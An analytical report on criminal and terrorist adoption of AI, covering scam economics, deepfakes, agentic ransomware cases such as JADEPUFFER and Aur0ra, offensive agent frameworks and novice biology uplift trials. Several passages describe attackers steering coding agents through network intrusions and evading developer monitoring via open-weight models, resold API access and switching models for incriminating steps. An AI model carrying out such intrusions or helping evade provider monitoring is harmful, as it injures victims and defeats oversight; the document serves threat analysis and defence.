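| Revenue per operation | $3.2 million | $719,000 | 4.5 |
| Revenue per day | $4,838 | $518 | 9.3 |
| Transfers per day | 35.1 | 3.89 | 9.0 |

Chainalysis compared different operations to get these figures. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* interprets them as the same operation reaching more people and converting more of them into paying victims. But a gang with nine times the staff would also handle about nine times as many transfers, and it could more easily afford AI tools. The AI-linked operations may have been the biggest ones before they bought those tools.

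The data could also understate the effect of AI. A scammer who uses a free chatbot or pays by credit card leaves no link on the blockchain, so Chainalysis would count them among the operations without AI.

Chainalysis's figures are good evidence that large scam operations buy AI, but weak evidence that AI multiplied their income by 4.5. Nobody has yet compared each operation's income before and after its first payment to an AI vendor. Chainalysis could do this, because the blockchain records the date of every payment.

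AI has probably raised but not removed the limit on how many victims a scam operation can handle. SmarterArticles' *The AI Fraud Factory* (2026) describes an August talk by Eric Huber, who investigates fraud for TD Bank. He demonstrated software that suggests the next reply to a victim, and stressed that such tools help a person run the scam rather than automate it. Many of the people running these scams are trafficking victims in Cambodia and Myanmar who face punishment if they miss their targets. Operations that pay their workers almost nothing have less reason to replace them with software.

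Official figures show much less AI use. The FBI's complaint centre, IC3, recorded $8.6 billion in investment fraud losses and $929 million in romance fraud losses in 2025. According to Shadow AI Watch, complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $632 million of the investment losses, or about 7%, but this figure includes only cases in which victims noticed the AI.

Not everyone who took up AI quickly got rich. When forum members discussed a profitable AI-generated "influencer" in late 2023, one predicted that if 5,000 people tried to copy it, 4,995 would fail.

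### Voice and video impersonation

Many figures on impersonation don't isolate crimes that used fake voices or faces. Chainalysis reported that impersonation scams grew by 1,400% in 2025, but this includes any scam in which someone poses as a company or an official. One of its main examples is a wave of text messages about unpaid road tolls, which need no cloned voice. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'Deepfake as a service' sees 39% spike in dark web conversations*, reports a rise in discussion, which could mean more crimes or just more curiosity. IC3 puts losses from business email scams at $3 billion, but that total doesn't show how many of the scams involved a fake voice or video.

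Fake voices and faces seem to have caught on in romance scams and for getting past identity checks. In early 2025, one forum member said he answered messages in a cloned voice to gain people's trust, and used live fake video only in "very specific cases". SmarterArticles mentions Nigerian fraud rings that forge selfies to pass banks' identity checks. When forum members discussed using fake voices and faces to defraud companies, they were mostly talking about news reports.

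The consequences of failure may explain some of this difference. Someone whose forged selfie fails a bank's check can often try again with another, but an employee who hears a chief executive's fake voice falter during a call may warn the whole company.

### Bot accounts

Hughes and colleagues list social media bots among the few areas where AI has had a major effect, but they don't count the accounts. Bot operators were already automating their posts, so AI mostly replaced text they used to copy from templates. It may also make the bots harder to catch, because platforms look for repeated patterns and AI can word every post differently. Operators still had to do much of the work by hand, adding automated posts slowly so platforms wouldn't ban them.

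Some forum members have started using their accounts to try to get chatbots to mention their products. They post on sites such as Reddit, which chatbots draw on for their answers. One member claimed to own over 30% of the sources that a chatbot used on a niche topic, but said this had not yet brought him any visitors.

### Why malware was slower

Malware developers were slower to benefit. Up to the end of 2025, Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of a forum member using AI to find a new software flaw or to make malware meaningfully better.

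The table compares malware development up to mid-2026 with the other crimes. The first three columns are features from Rogers's theory of how innovations spread. The ratings are rough judgements. A low rating in the last column favours adoption.

| Crime | Relative advantage | Ease of use | Ease of trial | Tolerance of error | Added detection risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images | High | High | High | High | Low for images of adults, high for children |
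| Romance and investment scams | High | Medium | High | High | Low |
| Voice and video impersonation | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low in live calls, higher in identity checks | Low |
| Bot accounts | Medium | Medium | High | High | Low |
| Malware development | Low for beginners, medium for coders | Low | Medium | Low | Medium |

Malware differs from the crimes where take-up was quick mainly because AI is harder to use for it and mistakes do more damage. If one in ten of a scammer's messages is nonsense, the scammer loses perhaps a tenth of the replies and can send more messages. But a single faulty program can alert the victim's security staff and end the operation. AI-written malware also offers beginners little advantage over ready-made scripts.

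Ratings like these are easy to fit to outcomes that are already known, and five crimes are too few to show which of the five features matters most. The Grok episode is better evidence that ease of use matters, because use soared within days of the change. A fairer test of the table would be to rate a crime that offenders have only begun to commit with AI, and then see whether take-up matches the ratings.

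Adoption rates differ so much between crimes that no single rate can describe "criminals". Dupont and colleagues found little more than curiosity about AI in the first half of 2025, but they had excluded sexual images from their sample. Including them would have averaged two groups with little in common. Most people who used Grok to undress someone in a photo had probably never made such an image before, so they count mainly as newcomers, *M*, in the harm equation. The scam operations that paid AI vendors were mostly existing offenders changing their tools, *S*.

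## How frictions fall

Adoption frictions can disappear even if AI gets no better at crime. Someone may package a skill so that other offenders no longer have to learn it, or access to a model may become cheap and anonymous. Offenders may see a new method succeed and copy it. An offender who can no longer make money the old way also has less to lose by experimenting.

Intrusions run by AI agents are a useful test of these explanations. Anthropic reported two early cases in 2025, and by the end of November 2026 several governments were warning about such attacks.

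### The first reported cases

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a cybercriminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The agent helped break into networks, choose which data to take and write the ransom demands. The criminal threatened to publish the data instead of locking it. A ransomware gang normally divides this work among several people, so the case suggested that an agent could replace some of them. The case is weaker evidence of how much such criminals earn, because AI developers seldom learn whether a victim paid.

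Anthropic's November 2025 report described espionage by a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code against about 30 targets and got into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work. If those percentages measure working time, the same people could have run at most five to ten times as many operations, because they still had to do the other 10% to 20% themselves.

Critics doubted that the AI had achieved much. ICAEW's *November cyber roundup* notes Anthropic's admission that Claude made up usernames and passwords and presented public information as secret. Someone had to check such claims, which used up part of the time saved. Even a complete success by state-backed spies would have been weak evidence about ordinary criminals, who have more to fear from the police. In both cases the attackers had used a hosted model and its developer had caught them, which gave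 others little reason to copy them.

### JADEPUFFER

In July 2026, Sysdig, a cloud security company, reported what it considered the first documented ransomware operation driven from start to finish by a language model. It named the operator JADEPUFFER. The agent got into an internet-facing server through a known software flaw, moved on to its real target and attacked the victim's main database. Expel's *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026) adds that the agent on its own retried failed steps, which raised its chance of success.

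"From start to finish" describes only part of the crime, because people still chose the targets and supervised the attacks, as Lyne and MacColl noted. Sysdig's own staff discussed the human direction behind the agent in *JADEPUFFER* (2026), an episode of the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast. The episode describes the case more cautiously, as "one of the first".

Cawley (2026) reports in *Experts warn of the 'first documented case of agentic ransomware'* that the operation lost the data it had encrypted. Ransomware gangs need victims to believe that paying will get their files back, so an agent that destroys the files can complete an attack and still damage the gang's business. Mascellino (2026) reports in *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* that the operator still ran a second campaign later that month, using software built to destroy the files of AI models.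 Victims of such an attack have little reason to pay unless they believe the attacker kept a copy.

### Aur0ra

The group behind the Aur0ra ransomware gave its agents a narrower job. In late August, Sophos recovered records showing that the attackers gave stolen logins, targets and goals to agents in Cursor, a commercial coding assistant (Markovic, 2026, *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work*). The agents mapped the victims' networks, looked for more passwords and worked towards administrator access with little help. People still carried out the initial break-in and released the ransomware.

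The Hacker News' *Aurora Ransomware Operators Use Cursor AI in Attacks Against 10 Targets* (2026) describes attacks in which the agents gained administrator control of some networks. The group later named three of those victims on its leak site. Gangs usually name victims to pressure those who haven't paid, so a listing is evidence of a successful attack but not of income.

There is better evidence that the group made money. CloudSEK's *Caught in 4K* describes records from a misconfigured server in which a victim and an Aur0ra operator negotiated and agreed on a payment. CloudSEK and the tracing company TRM Labs followed the money into a laundering network that handled payments from several victims. The server also held evidence of AI-assisted planning, but none of this shows that the operator would have earned less without AI.

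The group still worried about detection. One operator told an agent to stop what it was doing and try "less noisy" methods. This worry seems to have changed how the group used AI without stopping the group from using it.

The attackers used Anthropic's models almost exclusively at first, then added others, including some from xAI and the Chinese developer Moonshot. Sophos thinks they may have added these models because they had moved from building tools to attacking networks. That would fit the idea that offenders use the best commercial model for harmless-looking work and other models for the incriminating steps. However, another investigation found a Claude agent in the attacks too.

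### 3AM

The security company Bitdefender investigated a September attack on a group of UK schools, which Baciu describes in *3AM Hits European Schools*. The attacker was an affiliate of the 3AM gang, someone who carries out attacks with the gang's ransomware. After breaking into one school, the attacker linked the schools' separate account systems and used the links to reach other schools. Apart from the ransomware, the attacker used only standard Windows functions and a few public tools.

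Bitdefender inferred the use of AI mainly from timing. In nine retries of failed commands, the attacker took 40 to 101 seconds to try again, however much of the command had changed. A person would normally need longer for a complete rewrite than for a small correction. Starting a new task took minutes, which suggests that a person chose each task and a model handled the retries. Some commands also contained mistakes typical of a model writing from memory.

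This is reasonable evidence but well short of proof. Bitdefender couldn't examine the attacker's computer, so it doesn't know which model the attacker used, or even whether a person was copying text back and forth between a chatbot and the school's network. Baciu therefore calls the attack a hybrid. In *Cyber researchers issue warning over 'hybrid AI' ransomware capabilities*, Woollacott (2026) introduces the case with the phrase "AI-automated attacks", which overstates the evidence.

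In the Aur0ra case, and probably in the 3AM case, the agents worked mostly in the middle of the crime script, between the break-in and the ransom. This is also the part that cyber range tests cover best. An agent that speeds up this part helps most when the gang already has plenty of stolen logins and enough people to negotiate.

### The rise since September

The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), published on 24 November, reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks on organisations in several sectors. The agency attributed the rise to *agentic offensive frameworks*, programs that connect a model to existing hacking tools so that it can plan an attack, run the tools, read the results and decide what to do next. Developers built them for companies to test their own security. The best known, ARTEX, was allegedly behind an October attack on the European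 Commission, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

Attackers combined the frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell access to commercial models without permission. The attacks exploited familiar weaknesses, such as passwords left in published code and unchanged default settings. Faisal (2026) adds in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that some attacks caused downtime and others gave attackers a foothold that an agent or a person could use later.

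The NCSC said the tools the agents run provide "no new capability", but that the frameworks contribute to "an uplift in capability". Both can be true, because doing the same thing faster and more cheaply also counts as uplift. The attacker could already have used all the tools by hand, but an agent can go from finding a weakness to exploiting it in minutes, try every password it comes across and keep going all night at little cost.

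Neither Martin nor Faisal reports a count to support the word "marked". The NCSC helps organisations with real incidents, and one of the post's three authors was an incident handler, so it has more direct evidence than a survey of victims. But the NCSC also describes the frameworks as noisy and easy to detect. It could therefore be missing attackers who use AI quietly, and some of the apparent rise may come from investigators learning what to look for.

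Other governments described much the same thing. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, warned on 30 November that attackers were using the same techniques against the same weaknesses, but faster and on more organisations (Zurier 2026, *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*). Switzerland, Italy and Germany issued similar alerts (Otto 2026, *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*). These agencies probably share information, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five separate investigations would be.

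In December the NCSC also published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, about the progress of the leading models. This is compatible with the November post, which described the models attackers were using, mostly cheaper and older ones. If that description is right, the autumn's attacks don't yet reflect what the best models can do.

### Which frictions fell

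Of the ways frictions fall, packaging has the best evidence. Many forum members had failed with AI because they couldn't tell which part of its output was wrong. A framework that reads error messages and tries again does some of that checking for them. Its developers have also done the hard work of connecting the model to the tools, so users don't have to. The Aur0ra group seems to have done the same on a smaller scale. Sophos is highly confident that the group used AI to test its own tools against security software and then gave similar technology to its associates.

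If packaging is the main cause, the newcomers should include many people with little skill. In *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions*, Geller (2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike warned that low-skilled hackers will probably become much more dangerous within 12 months. This is a forecast, and nobody has published a breakdown of the autumn's attackers by skill. CrowdStrike also told reporters that it was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents, which suggests that many of the adopters were existing offenders.

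There is also fairly good evidence that cheap and anonymous access lowers frictions, since the NCSC named it as a cause. Offenders who use open-weight models avoid the developer's monitoring altogether. With resold access, the developer can see the requests but may not know who is making them. Either way, using AI adds less to the offender's risk of arrest.

Low cost also makes unreliable tools worth using. In an invented example, an offender who pays $2,000 for access to a network and stands to gain $5,000 must succeed 40% of the time to break even. If an agent can look for its own way in, at $5 in computing per attempt, the offender breaks even at one success in 1,000. Being noticed also matters less. A victim who notices an attack can stop it more easily, but that doesn't identify the offender to the police, and the agent can move on to the next organisation.

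Copying among offenders is harder to show. Many groups began using the same few frameworks within weeks, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-backed groups use ARTEX. Copying would produce this pattern, but so would many people separately finding the same free software. Publicity, including the official warnings that name the frameworks, may also have contributed. Researchers could test for copying by checking whether use spread first among offenders who were in contact with each other.

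There is little sign that the loss of an old income source caused the rise. The falling share of ransomware victims who pay may have led some gangs to experiment, but that share had been falling for two years, and no obvious source of criminal income closed shortly before September.

Better models could also explain the timing. The first models to complete the 32-step simulated attack came out only in April. Open-weight models lag some months behind, so they may have become good enough for this work only shortly before September. If so, inadequate open models, rather than friction, caused much of the 13-month delay between Anthropic's first report and the rise. This explanation is somewhat weakened by the fact that attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, which less capable models can handle.

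Hughes and colleagues' forum data end in July, so they can't settle the question, but their findings may help explain the rise. Forum members had been taking up Claude for ordinary coding in large numbers since January, and the Aur0ra group ran its intrusions through an ordinary coding assistant. People who had spent months learning to direct a coding agent would have needed little more practice to direct one in an intrusion. Researchers looking for a market in adapted tools might have seen no warning, because the frameworks were free.

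### The report on overwhelmed security firms

The most widely repeated evidence of a surge comes from a single survey, in which the Reuters reporter Raphael Satter collected figures from 16 cybersecurity, technology and insurance firms. BNN Bloomberg carried the story on 30 November as *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026), and other outlets followed. Most firms reported large increases in October, many of them between 30% and 100%. Kobie (2026) opens *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* by saying that breaches have doubled, which is the top of that range.

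Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026), a reprint of the Reuters story, gives the figures by firm:

| Firm | What it counted | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| GuidePoint Security | Calls for response teams from regular customers | Five times as many |
| Sygnia | Attacks | Three times as many as in October 2025 |
| Wiz | Requests to investigate suspected breaches | Three times as many |
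| Cisco | Incidents | More than double its 2026 average |
| Kroll | Incidents | Up 72% on October 2025 |
| Arctic Wolf, eSentire, Veeam | Incidents or critical cases | Up by about two-thirds |
| LevelBlue | Incidents | Up 60% on October 2025 |
| Rapid7 | Incidents | Up 41% on October 2025 |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Incidents | Up 27% on October 2025 |
| Sophos, Huntress | Incidents | Flat on October 2025 |

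The largest increases are mostly in requests for help, which can grow faster than attacks. On 29 October, Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had from January to June. A company that one firm turns away will call another, so several firms may count the same victim. Some callers may not be victims, and *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines* (Sabin, 2026) lists false alarms among the things overwhelming security staff. Researchers' discoveries also create work for security firms, even when no criminal is involved. On 21 October, European governments took sites offline because researchers had used AI to find old flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use.

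The counts also include every incident, whatever tools the attacker used, so the link to AI comes from experts' explanations of the increase. Rapid7's Christiaan Beek described a "year-long climb in volume", so part of the increase since October 2025 happened before September.

The claim that hackers were too busy to collect ransoms has an even narrower source, a single message from one gang. Sygnia's chief executive, Guy Segal, told Reuters that an American firm had tried to pay the gang and received the reply "We are too busy currently." Segal's company had turned the firm away, so he was probably repeating what someone else told him. The gang may have been overloaded, as Cl0p seemed to be in 2023, or it may have been stalling for some other reason.

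### More attacks and more damage

The increase in incidents seems real, since so many firms reported one, but damage may have grown much less. Beek said that minor intrusions were spiking while the number of severe incidents Rapid7 handled stayed level. Suppose that a firm used to see 100 incidents, of which ten were severe and cost $1 million each, while the other 90 cost $20,000 each. The total would be $11.8 million. If minor incidents then pushed the count up by 41%, the total would rise to $12.6 million, an increase of only 7%. (The costs and the number of severe incidents are invented.)

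Rapid7's figure could miss some of the damage. Severe incidents require the most specialists, so a firm whose specialists were all busy would handle the same number even if more occurred. The footholds that the NCSC described may also lead to serious attacks months later.

Attackers can also do more damage without becoming more skilled if victims can't get help. If a victim takes an extra week to find an available security firm, the intruder has more time to steal data. Sophos saw no more incidents than a year earlier but billed 23% more hours, so each incident seems to have taken more work. The attacks could have been worse, or clients could just have been more cautious.

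A single theft could outweigh all of this. Also on 29 October, hackers stole $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, equal to about 29% of all losses reported to the FBI in 2025. Reuters mentions the theft in its report on "Black October", the security industry's name for a month of breaches attributed to AI, but doesn't explain what role AI played. If AI was essential to the theft, the rise has already caused enormous damage. If it wasn't, the public evidence points to many more attacks and an unknown, possibly modest, increase in losses.

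### Judging the RUSI forecast

On 27 August, Lyne and MacColl forecast in their RUSI paper that criminals would not adopt agents widely unless existing methods became much less profitable. By then, the Aur0ra group was already using agents inside victims' networks. The NCSC dates the rise to September.

Much of the paper's reasoning holds up well. Attackers kept to familiar methods and weak targets, people kept control of the extortion, and at least one gang may have had more victims than it could handle. Lyne and MacColl had also argued that gangs do the minimum that works. That was a good reason to expect slow adoption when setting up an agent took months of skilled work, but once anyone could download a framework, using one could become the easiest approach that works.

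The gang in the earlier example needed 15 months to recover the cost of three months learning an AI tool. If a ready-made framework cuts the learning time to a week, the cost falls from $125,000 to about $9,600, and the gang recovers it in five weeks. The gang now has a good reason to switch, even though its old methods pay as well as before.

The condition in the forecast therefore looks wrong, at least for intrusions. Lyne and MacColl could reply that falling ransom payments had already met the condition, or that adoption still isn't wide. "Widely" has no agreed threshold, and dozens of groups could be a small minority of all offenders. Some of the attackers were working for states and had no profits to protect. Judging the forecast fairly would require counting the gangs that regularly use agents and comparing their incomes before and after September.

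Defenders may soon provide a better test by fixing the weaknesses that agents have been exploiting. The NCSC says that basic security measures would prevent nearly everything it has seen. If organisations adopt them, attackers will either go back to phishing and stolen passwords or pay for better models and frameworks that are harder to detect. Lyne and MacColl's own argument, that criminals innovate when their income is under threat, suggests that they would pay.

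## Terrorism and mass-casualty weapons

Nearly all the evidence on adoption comes from offenders who want money, and only some of it applies to terrorists. A ransomware gang can let an agent fail against most of its targets and soon learn whether the tool is profitable, but someone who wants to kill many people may get only one attempt. Terrorists seem to distrust unfamiliar tools at least as much as profit-seeking offenders do. Fear of arrest affects them differently, and slow adoption is much less reassuring when a single attack could kill thousands.

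### Guns, bombs and the exceptions

Historians have observed that modern terrorists rely almost exclusively on two old weapons, the gun and the bomb. Koehler-Derrick and Milton (2019) start from this observation in *Choose Your Weapon* and argue that goals and size explain much of the difference in how groups use them. In *Rifling Through the Terrorists' Arsenal*, Jackson and Frelinger (2007) examined a random sample of terrorist incidents and also found significant differences in how groups used particular weapons. Both findings fit the rational choice perspective, since the groups seem to pick weapons that suit their purposes and means.

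The National Interest's *Low-Tech Terrorism* attributes terrorists' preference for familiar weapons to reliability. These weapons have comparatively modest effects, but a group can count on them, while an exotic weapon may not work at all. The article quotes the terrorism researcher Brian Jenkins, who wrote in 1985 that terrorists "appear to be more imitative than innovative". When they do innovate, they usually adapt something that already works, as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 did with passenger aircraft.

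The record of unconventional plots suggests that this caution is sensible. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) gives figures from a database of plots by non-state groups and individuals, covering only those with an apparent intent to release something harmful. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

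| Type of plot | Plots | Plotters used the weapon | 100 or more casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 387 | 214 (55%) | 11 (3%) |
| Biological | 89 | 23 (26%) | 0 |
| Radiological | 42 | 3 (7%) | 0 |

Plots that nobody discovered are missing. Most of those probably came to nothing, so the real success rates could be even lower.

Some groups have wanted exotic weapons anyway. The National Interest reports that al-Qaeda was interested in acquiring a nuclear weapon as early as 1992 and that one of its agents tried to buy uranium. A group that wants more casualties than guns can produce has a reason to accept a much higher risk of failure.

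### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo accepted that risk. It set up a weapons laboratory in 1990 and focused first on biology, according to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror*. Its first attacks used a harmless product, and nobody noticed them. It then released a different biological agent over a Tokyo neighbourhood in 1993, without injuring anyone.

The cult had more success with chemical weapons. On 20 March 1995, its members released a nerve agent on the Tokyo underground, killing thirteen people and injuring more than 5,500, according to Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. The attack was terrible, but by the cult's own standards it achieved little for five years of work. A month later, two men with a home-made truck bomb killed 168 people in Oklahoma City.

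Bleek concludes in *CNS Issue Brief* that repeated failures did not dissuade the Aum cult. A business with the same results would have gone back to what it knew, just as a fraudster drops a tool that loses money. Aum had no such financial test, and its leaders could treat each failure as a reason to try something else. Frictions that work by making a method unprofitable may therefore have little effect on such a group.

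According to a report from the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, many experts expected the Tokyo attack to inspire imitators, while others did not. The sceptics look closer to the truth so far, since Koehler-Derrick and Milton could still describe an almost exclusive reliance on guns and bombs 24 years later. But there are very few cases to learn from. Bleek counts Aum's biological programme as one of only two known attempts of its kind by anyone other than a state.

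### Tacit knowledge

Aum's biological weapons efforts failed even though the cult had money, time and trained scientists. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary who led a study of the cult, pointed to a lack of practical skill. He said growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", while a trained chemist can follow a recipe, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Researchers use the term *tacit knowledge* for practical skill that written instructions do not convey.

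Kenney (2010), in *Beyond the Internet*, distinguishes *techne*, abstract technical knowledge that a manual can contain, from *mētis*, know-how that people get from experience. He uses the distinction to challenge the common belief that terrorists can train online without camps or practice.

The problem is worse in biology because organisms are sensitive to handling and behave unpredictably. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists for her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* and found that programmes rarely achieved what their sponsors expected, however much they spent. Her earlier article, *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), argues that even a programme that gathers the right information and experts can fail, because success depends on intangible factors. In 2024 she extended the argument to AI. According to George Mason University's summary of her views (2024),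 new tools don't remove the barrier because they require new expertise.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), writing for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, object in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the term lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without, and a whole procedure in weeks to months, but needs years to learn to diagnose undocumented failures. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills, so inexperience is a weak protection.

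State programmes needed weapons that worked predictably and in quantity, while a terrorist might settle for much less. Jia and colleagues mention students as proof that people learn quickly, but those students mostly had teachers and a working laboratory. Unlike the manuals Kenney had in mind, a chatbot can answer questions and look at a photograph of a failed experiment. Researchers can test whether that makes up for the lack of a teacher.

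### Trials with novices

Four trials published in 2026 tested how much AI helps novices with biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues) had them work in a real laboratory, and *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues) gave them problems on a computer. Gupta and colleagues, mostly at Amazon, asked for written attack plans, as did the AI company Reflection in its *Beam Model Technical Report*.

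| Trial | Novices | Comparison | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | AI and internet, or internet alone | Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5, o3 and others | 5.2% finished the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | AI and internet, or internet alone | Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and others | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527, about 140 of them in biology | AI, or internet search | An unnamed model before its release | No material uplift in biology |
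| Reflection | A small group | One AI model or another | Beam and Kimi K3 | No significant difference |

The laboratory trial is the most informative about tacit knowledge. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 and worked without human guidance. The core tasks were to grow cells, assemble DNA and produce a harmless virus. The models' safety filters were switched off. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI finished all three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, which makes sense if much of the skill is easier to show than to describe.

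The AI group did get further, with higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial was too small to give a more precise estimate because the tasks were much harder than expected. Experts and forecasters had predicted that 12% would finish without AI and 27% with it, but so few finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

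A later reanalysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), makes the result look less like evidence for tacit knowledge. It draws on the AI group's chats and laboratory notebooks. In the DNA task, participants first had to choose the right materials, which takes no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 people as choosing correctly, 12 of whom succeeded. But many had ordered wrong materials along with the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used a combination and a method that could work, so the success rate at the bench was up to 41%, not 21%. The models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

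The 41% figure is probably too high for novices in general, since people who chose the right materials may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, the next model may fix the bad advice, though not a novice's poor laboratory technique. If the reanalysis is right, a trial with current models would probably find more uplift.

AI already helped much more on computer-based tasks. Zhang and colleagues gave novices up to 13 hours on the longest problems. *Novice Uplift?* (2026), a commentary on the trial, notes that accuracy was still low, at about 17% with AI and 5% without. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so the novices were not getting the best out of them. Most participants (89.6%) said safeguards gave them little difficulty.

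The UK AI Security Institute has reported stronger effects. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable laboratory plan for recreating a virus as they were with the internet alone. The institute also said novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI's help.

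Gupta and colleagues found less uplift for biological weapons than for the other three types they studied. But their standard was demanding. They counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the scale, both for people writing a plan from scratch and for people revising one. The model did meet that standard for radiological weapons. Amazon then changed the model's training and filters, and it no longer met the standard when retested.

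Reflection's trial, from November 2026, appears to be the newest. It tested whether Beam helps a novice plan more than Kimi K3 does, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Reflection concluded that neither model offers material uplift, but the trial can't support that conclusion because comparing two models shows only which one helps more. It could hardly show even that, because the sample was small and one result was extreme.

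None of these trials tested the strongest models of late 2026. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic says Claude Fable 5 could give "significant uplift" to someone developing a biological weapon. But current models still make errors that a novice would miss. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 30.6% on *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a test of planning routine DNA work. Asking it repeatedly produced more correct plans, but somebody then had to recognise which ones were correct.

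### People who already have the skill

Novices may be the wrong people to study. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* (2026) argues that AI will make experts dangerous before it makes novices dangerous. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. This matches the evidence from hacking forums, where AI coding helped people who could already program.

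Developers seem to share the concern. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, a safety report from June 2026, concludes that the related model Mythos 5 could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. In September, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists used its products for worrying biological research (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). Their work could have supported weapons development, but that is not evidence that any of them intended to build a weapon.

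Adoption frictions are weakest for biologists who use AI at work every day. They have already learned to use it and catch its errors, and their requests look normal. The risk is limited because very few biologists want to hurt anyone, not because the tool is hard for them to use.

Automation could also reduce the need for skill. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where agents turn plain requests into experiments. People still built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and dealt with equipment failures. Turner notes that the work doesn't show that a novice could use the laboratory to do anything dangerous.

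### When one adopter is enough

Adoption frictions probably limit most would-be attackers more than they limit fraudsters. A biological project takes months or years, an error can ruin all of it or kill the person who made it, and the attacker can't test the weapon on a thousand victims, as a fraudster can test a scam. Attackers can also use guns and bombs, which are available and effective.

Fear of arrest could deter even an attacker who expects to die. The threat of prison may mean nothing to such a person, but an arrest beforehand would stop the attack. Monitoring by AI companies could therefore discourage them from using a hosted model. The companies are also more likely to call the police about a planned attack than about a romance scam. Fear of arrest also gives attackers a reason to prefer open-weight models, which nobody monitors.

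Frictions that stop 99 of every 100 offenders from adopting a type of fraud would reduce it to a minor nuisance, but the same frictions would still leave a serious risk of a mass-casualty attack. Suppose 100 people would consider such an attack with AI's help, and each would have a 1% chance of succeeding. If all of them tried, the chance of at least one success would be 63%. If frictions stopped 90 of them, it would be about 10%, and if frictions stopped 99, it would be 1%. For an attack that would kill 100,000 people, a 1% chance amounts to 1,000 expected deaths.

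Forecasters also expect frictions and bottlenecks to absorb some, but not all, of the uplift. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters judged an outbreak caused by people to be twice as likely if a repeat of the laboratory trial found that AI made novices five times as successful.

### What an absence of attacks can show

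It is tempting to take comfort from the fact that none of the 89 biological plots caused 100 casualties. The *rule of three* shows how little comfort that is. If each of *n* independent attempts has a chance *p* of causing a disaster, the chance that none of them does is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this equal to 5%. For small *p*, that happens when *n* × *p* is about 3. No events in *n* trials therefore leaves an upper 95% limit of about

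3 / *n*

For 89 plots, the limit is 3/89, or about 3.4% per plot. The true figure could be close to zero, but the record can't establish that. In the trial by Gupta and colleagues, technical experts gave the AI-assisted biological plans an average 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties. If each of the 89 real plots had had that chance, the probability of no mass-casualty attack would still have been about 10%.

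By the same rule, fifty years without an attack would put the upper limit on the annual risk at 6%. At that rate, the chance of at least one attack in the next ten years would be 46%. Showing that the annual risk was below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 years without an attack.

The absence of an increase in fraud is much better evidence, because offenders make millions of attempts, so even a small change in their success rate should show up in the losses.

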